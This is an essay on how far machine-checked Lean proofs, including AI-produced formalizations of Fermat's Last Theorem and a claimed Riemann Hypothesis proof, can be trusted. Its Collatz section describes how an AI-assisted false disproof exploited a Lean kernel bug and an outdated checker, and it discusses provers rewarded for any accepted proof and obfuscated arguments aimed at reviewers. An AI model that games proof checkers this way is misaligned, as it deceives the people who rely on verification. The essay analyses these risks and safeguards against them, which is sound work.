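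When Buzzard applied for funding in 2023, typical formalization projects covered at most a few hundred pages. He therefore proposed to prove a conditional theorem in Lean, namely that a precise list of theorems known in the 1980s implies Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the project's page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the grant ends in September 2029 and Taylor planned most of the route, a modern variant of the original proof.

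One of the cited leaves is Barry Mazur's 1970s theorem about elliptic curves, which every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on. The first chapter of the blueprint shows it in blue, the same colour as Wiles's theorem. Buzzard points out that the two nodes are completely different, since the project has to prove Wiles's theorem but plans to assume Mazur's. A reader can't tell from the colour alone whether the project still has to prove a result or plans to assume it.

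By April 2026, Buzzard and his collaborators had a complete Lean proof that a certain space of automorphic forms is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians knew this in the 1960s, so the plan allowed the team to assume it, but Buzzard wanted some of the proof's main objects in Mathlib. He had taught a course that reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to 1980s results and one more recent theorem, and had seen nothing that particularly worried him. He was confident of finishing the formal reduction by 2029 but saw no way to formalize the whole proof by then. AI systems were still poor at writing the difficult definitions. When he asked one to define Hilbert modular forms in Lean, its first two attempts were wrong and the third was nearly right. He challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem.

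Four months later, Claude took five days to formalize the part of Mazur's theorem that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete proof that a team of Claude agents had written in eleven days in August. The proof contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, and it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself.

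This proof has no cited leaves, but it does not prove all the theorems that a blueprint would have cited. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, explains that Claude proved the deep theorems by Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that the argument needs, so anyone who wants to use Mazur's theorem in general still has to cite Mazur. In *FLT*, a post on Xena, Buzzard writes that the agents followed a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, while he has been formalizing a more modern proof. His project continues, and in a passage that ajs1998 (2026) quotes on Hacker News, he says that he had also promised to contribute code to Lean's library.

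The result barely changed how much mathematicians trust the theorem. The Next Web reports that Buzzard considers Wiles's proof 99.9% likely to be correct, and thinks the formalization follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing to it. This is good evidence that experts can judge the reliability of a theorem they have studied intensively for thirty years, but most cited theorems have received far less attention.

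### Sources behind the source

When a proof graph shows a cited theorem as a leaf, it omits the results that its proof relies on. The paper that proves the theorem cites other papers, which cite others, so the full argument extends beyond the graph.

Claude's agents ran into this while planning. One agent had estimated that a certain lemma would take a few days to prove. On the fourth day, another noticed that the proof needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project expected to take months. The main argument also needed Ribet's theorem near its end. What looked like a small separate lemma therefore shared one of the largest sources in the whole proof. (For the particular curve that arises from a counterexample to Fermat, the agent found a shortcut.)

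The effect of a shared source depends on how the theorem T uses the leaves. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in each of two leaves. If T needs both, the chance that both hold is about 90% when they are independent, but 95% when a shared source makes them either both true or both false. Sharing therefore helps in this case. If the leaves belong to two alternative proofs of T, the chance that at least one holds is 99.75% when they are independent, but only 95% when they share a source in this way. Two proofs with different citations may therefore be no more secure than one if the citations rely on the same source.

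Cited papers can also rely on each other, or on an earlier version of the theorem that the graph is meant to prove. The kernel prevents circular reasoning only among formal proofs.

Software can trace these connections only in part. In *TheoremGraph*, Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11.7 million theorem-like statements from mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv and proposed 18.3 million dependencies between them. About 14.9 million of these are within a single paper. The other 3.5 million lead to another paper, but apparently only about 130,000 of them, or 4%, identify the particular statement rather than the paper as a whole. Mathematicians tend to cite papers instead of lemmas and expect expert readers to find what they need.

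Even within papers, the links are uncertain. Kurgan and colleagues used a language model to judge the proposed links in 500 papers, and it confirmed 68% of them. It confirmed 98.8% of the links found by following explicit cross-references, the most reliable method, but only 43% of those guessed from shared notation. The judge also found 6,372 links that the program had missed, so the program found about 61% of all the links the judge accepted. If the program finds each link independently with that probability, it will recover a whole four-link chain of citations only about 14% of the time.

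Few of the published statements have a known counterpart in Lean. The researchers searched for the closest published statement to each of about 386,000 Lean declarations, and a language model accepted 47,952 of the pairs as versions of the same result. These pairs cover at most 0.4% of the published statements, although the search did not look for every paper that restates the same theorem. For most cited leaves, a program can often find the right paper, but the reader still has to find the theorem in it and follow its sources.

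### Checking quotations against the source

Misquotation is easier to catch than an error in a source, because a reader only has to compare two statements. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a test of AI systems on research-level theoretical computer science. The test has 398 theorems from 138 recent papers. A system has to prove each theorem in ordinary prose without seeing the paper it comes from, but may use results from a fixed library of the earlier work that the paper cites.

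Before scoring, one step checks whether the results quoted in the proof match the statements in their sources, and also rewrites the proof. Three runs of GPT-5.5 then judge the rewritten proof without seeing the library, and at least two must accept it. If the check misses a misquoted theorem, the judges can catch it only from their own knowledge. The check also doesn't test whether a quoted theorem is true, so it would pass an accurate quotation of Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem.

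One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct. This is encouraging, but the error rate could still be high. If a quarter of accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues also provide some evidence on how accurately a model can reproduce theorems. Their system used Claude Opus 4.8 to turn the published theorems into self-contained problems, mostly by inserting text from the source. After developing the system's rules on 21 problems, they reviewed 40 others by hand and judged every one faithful. These conditions were favourable because the model had access to the source and was instructed to copy from it.

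Models quoting from memory seem to do worse, although measurements are scarce. Excerpts of Claude's reasoning published by Anthropic show agents trying to recall the conditions of theorems in Wiles's papers, with question marks and several false starts. In one passage, Claude misremembered the class number of a certain quaternion algebra as 1. A standard formula gave a weighted count of 5/12, which did not fit a class number of 1, and Claude then worked out that the number was 2. Claude corrected itself because the class number had a consequence that Claude could calculate. A half-remembered condition on a theorem about partial differential equations may have no such check, so a reader needs the page of the source to verify it.

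### How often published theorems are wrong

Nobody appears to have measured what share of published theorems is false. Kurgan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that sorted 14,839 arXiv withdrawals by reason, but withdrawals reveal only the mistakes that authors noticed and admitted.

Large formalization projects provide a few data points. The Liquid Tensor Experiment found small imprecisions, the work on divided powers found a true theorem with a wrong proof, and Buzzard saw nothing new in the Fermat formalization. But people choose famous theorems to formalize, which other mathematicians have read most closely. New AI-written papers look worse, at least in their details, judging by the mistakes Nie and colleagues found in OpenAI's preprints.

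Agents that formalize a long argument also introduce false statements of their own. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early. These errors were in the agents' plan and not necessarily in the papers they followed, so they can't be used to estimate how reliable the literature is.

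A random sample would give a much better estimate. If somebody formalized 300 randomly chosen published theorems and all of them were true, one could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of published theorems are false. Buzzard mentions a group that spent $2,000 formalizing two research-level lemmas in March 2026. At that price the sample would cost $300,000, but those lemmas needed only simple definitions, and many published theorems need more complicated ones. Attempts to formalize some of the theorems would probably fail, and leaving those theorems out would bias the estimate, because false theorems have no valid proof and would always be among them.

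## Full formalization compared with accepting cited results

Nobody has measured how often published theorems are false, so anyone who has to accept or reject an AI-produced proof needs a rule about which nodes may stay unchecked. Four possible rules, from strictest to loosest, are:

- *Full formalization* allows no informal nodes.
- *Citations only* allows cited leaves, each with a formal statement, and no other informal nodes.
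- *Citations and review* also allows new lemmas with formal statements but no Lean proofs, if people have read and approved the prose proofs.
- *Mixed prose* allows an ordinary written proof, with Lean code for whichever parts the authors formalized.

| Rule | Errors that can get through | What a reader must trust | True results shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formalization | a wrong formal statement of the theorem, or a bug in the checker | the statement and its definitions, the axioms, the checking software | those that rely on mathematics nobody has formalized |
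| Citations only | also false or misquoted published theorems | also the cited papers and the Lean versions of their theorems | those with a new lemma that nobody has managed to formalize |
| Citations and review | also errors in new lemmas that reviewers miss | also the reviewers | those with new lemmas that nobody can or will review |
| Mixed prose | also invalid steps between nodes, and terms that change meaning | also every step outside the Lean code | almost none |

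For obfuscated arguments, the most important difference is between accepting only cited results and also accepting new statements whose prose proofs satisfy a reviewer. The second policy lets an author invent the statements that an obfuscated argument needs, and the argument can succeed if the reviewer misses a single error. Accepting only cited results prevents this, provided that the policy excludes sources written by the system that wrote the proof.

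### The rules applied to the six-node graph

In the six-node graph from the start of this report, the kernel has accepted the proofs of T, A, B and C. L1 is a new lemma with a one-page prose proof, and L2 cites a paper.

Under full formalization, a reader rejects T. The authors can still publish the conditional theorem, "(L1 and L2) implies T". Under citations only, T fails because of L1. If somebody proves L1 in Lean, T depends only on L2 and passes. Under citations and review, T passes once a reviewer has approved the page behind L1 and confirmed that it proves the Lean statement. Under mixed prose, T passes immediately. It would pass even if L1 and L2 had no Lean statements. The kernel would then have checked only C and the last step from A and B to T.

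A reader who is 99% confident in L2 and 95% confident in L1 after review can be about 94% confident that both hold, if the two are independent. A Lean proof of L1 raises this to 99%. Review gives less assurance that all the lemmas hold as their number grows, because each one adds a small chance of error.

Some proofs are also too long for reviewers to check fully. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the proof, then turned to computer checking.

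Requiring full formalization would have delayed acceptance of the disproof of the unit distance conjecture by a month, compared with accepting cited results. Within a week, the only part without a Lean proof was a sixty-year-old theorem by Golod and Shafarevich, so a policy that lets only cited results go unformalized would have admitted the disproof then.

Such delays are probably getting shorter. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that formalizing the Kepler proof took about 20 years of human work, whereas Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, AxiomMath has translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. A proof that relies on those pages may no longer need a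 cited leaf for them.

### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

Full formalization can also make it possible to accept a proof that no reviewer could read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture states that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, all have real part 1/2. If true, it limits how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a standard estimate.

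Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no written proof. He wrote in the note that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026).

Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out Buzzard's four questions for anyone who makes such a claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four the day after the announcement:

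1. *Is the formal statement right?* The proof uses the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis long before the proof existed.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof file.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
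4. *Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?* Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. The export contains no code that could run and interfere with them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules of the library compiled, and the comparison tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements. The five theorems include a generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family related to the zeta function, but not for broader classes of L-functions.

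On 22 November the log still listed the official kernel's check of the full export as unfinished, although the joint statement had already named that kernel among the successful checkers. Other checkers had finished by then. Xataka reports that every kernel accepted the proof and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

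This is extremely strong evidence that the theorem is true, although Alpöge himself does not yet understand every argument in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but by early December it had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

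### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

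*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes long passages from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug concerned types that contain collections of their own members. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner part (here, the list of trees) with an auxiliary type and checks that instead. If the inner part had a parameter that none of its components mentioned, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could supply a malformed expression as that parameter and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction.

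Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks these expressions before they reach the kernel. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly.

Nanoda checked the place the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component of a structure, nanoda did not verify that the expression named the right type of structure. The disproof put an expression with this fault in the place the kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

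On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. The Lean release notes (2026) warn that the bug could defeat even comparator, the tool recommended for proofs that might be dishonest, and advise users to update nanoda too. Lean's public *Test "nested-unused-param"* now requires checkers to reject a malformed definition of this kind.

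Independent checkers help because they are unlikely to have the same bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this reason for writing kernels in several programming languages. But using a different language is not enough. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the kernel's method for handling these types, so the two programs together gave little more assurance than one.

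Six days before the repair of the July bug, Lean had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants.

An honest author is very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident. The danger comes from systems that look for them, including a prover trained with rewards for any accepted proof. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts immediate suspicion, but a false lemma in an obscure field could go unnoticed for much longer.

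### What full formalization leaves to trust

In a prose proof, a reader has to trust every step, so a longer proof has more places to go wrong. With full formalization, the reader has to trust the theorem's formal statement and definitions, the axioms and logic, and the software and hardware that check the proof. This list is about the same length for a proof of 17 million lines as for one of 17 lines. Many people also use the same checkers for other proofs, so they have many chances to find bugs, and after a fix anyone can recheck old proofs. However, a single bug in a checker's kernel can cast doubt on every theorem checked with it.

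Full formalization still requires some trust. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. But those proofs also need a checker, and they assume that set theory is sound. Further proofs about checkers cannot remove every assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

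That assumption should not trouble most mathematicians. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated ordinary set theory into the kind of logic that Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets.

Flaws in software outside the kernel can also make a bad proof appear verified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a flaw in a function that extracts parts of text strings. Some Lean commands also rely on the compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, to carry out part of a proof.

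The main remaining risk is that the theorem is stated incorrectly. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because the kernel would reject any proof of the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

Checking a statement can also be a large job. AxiomMath has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable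 for some mistakes, such as leaving out a group, because the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But if one definition were broad enough to cover every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would still accept the proof.

Complete code may not contain the theorem in the paper's title. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture itself. A reader who required full formalization but did not ask Buzzard's first question could accept the conjecture as proved because the code has no placeholders.

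### Four views of a Lean certificate

Buzzard defends machine checking because he distrusts people's attention to detail. In a post on the Xena Project blog, he recalls that he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical matters nine years ago, which led him to Lean. His best reason is that a kernel applies the same checks to every step, regardless of the author's reputation. The false lemma in Voevodsky's work survived years of seminars partly because readers trusted him. But Buzzard does not think it is enough for a proof to compile. According to Hindustan Times, he told a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

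Hansen and his coauthors are concerned with the text that accompanies the code. Their best reason is that mathematicians learn methods and borrow lemmas from papers, and these may differ from what Lean checked, as they do in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Under citations only, another author could cite the version in the text and wrongly assume that Lean had verified it. This objection does not apply to Alpöge's release, which has no written proof, but it will apply to any explanation that people or models write from the code.

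Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that Lean offers a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI work that is too large to check directly. The computer checks the proof, and a person checks that the statement is the intended one. His best reason is that comparing a short statement with its translation takes far less work than reading hundreds of pages. He acknowledges that translation is hard, that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that the person still has to understand the definitions and assumptions.

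The Riemann proof fits Miranda's description almost perfectly, because Mathlib already contained a short, well-examined statement of the theorem. The classification of finite simple groups does not fit it, because it involves 5,600 lines of unfamiliar definitions. Miranda also hopes to extend the method to most of what people care about, including love, but those areas have no equivalent of Mathlib's agreed definitions to compare a statement with.

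Other mathematicians care more about what people learn from a proof than about certificates. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that few people doubted theorems such as Fermat's, so formalizing one is valuable mainly if others can use the result. In their example, the company Math, Inc. used AI to generate code for a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The team already working on that theorem found it easier to discard the code and write their own, with AI help, than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues want to formalize nearly all of mathematics, but they consider a poor formalization worse than none because it could waste money and discourage better work.

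According to The Indian Express, Tao said in an October lecture that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than a final solution, and that reaching solutions too quickly may stifle other ideas. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told the newspaper that a result is also valuable for the intuition and techniques it gives other researchers.

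These are good reasons to want more than a certificate, but not to disbelieve a theorem that has one. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean code was important for the Navier–Stokes result because hardly anyone could follow the paper. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, separates believing the Riemann proof from understanding it. He says that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably satisfy him. But he does not yet understand the proof and will have to do that work himself.

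### Safeguards for partly formalized graphs

Projects that cannot yet formalize everything can take other precautions. Most help more against honest mistakes than against obfuscated arguments.

| Safeguard | Against an honest mistake | Against an obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| List every axiom the theorem uses | reveals forgotten placeholders and extra assumptions | shows which leaves might be false, but not which one is |
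| State every leaf formally | exposes unmet conditions and invalid steps above the leaves | confines the error to the leaves |
| Name a source and a reviewer for each leaf | catches misquotations and some false lemmas | helps if every source is older than the project and independent of it |
| Try to refute each leaf | finds leaves with simple counterexamples | does little if nobody can decide the leaves |
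| Run independent checkers | catches bugs in one checker | does nothing, because the inferences are valid |

One command lists the axioms, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recommends running it on the main theorem. The list is most useful if the authors declared every leaf as a named axiom instead of leaving it as a placeholder or a hypothesis.

For a cited result, a named reviewer should confirm that the Lean statement claims no more than the source and record which version of the source they read. If the result turns out to be false, others can then check whether the error was in the source, the quotation or the translation into Lean. For a new lemma, the reviewer has to judge the proof itself, and naming the reviewer does not make a hard proof easier to judge.

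A failed refutation is stronger evidence that a leaf is true when the prover can refute a larger share of false leaves. If a leaf has a 5% chance of being false and the prover can refute 60% of similar false leaves, a failed attempt lowers the chance to about 2%. If the leaf depends on a statement that no available method can decide, the prover would fail whether the leaf was true or false, so the chance stays at 5%.

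Independent checkers defend against deliberate exploits such as the Collatz disproof, as long as they are up to date and do not share the kernel's design. According to Lean, exporting a proof and checking it with comparator still misses some kernel bugs unless an external checker such as nanoda also checks the proof. Researchers can also verify the checkers. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that his effort to prove a Lean checker correct had already exposed one soundness bug.

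Proving every invented leaf is the only way to rule out an obfuscated argument. A project with limited resources should therefore formalize its new lemmas before the old theorems it cites, unless it has a specific reason to doubt one of those theorems. In the six-node graph, this means proving L1 in Lean and publishing the result as "L2 implies T" until somebody formalizes the paper cited for L2.
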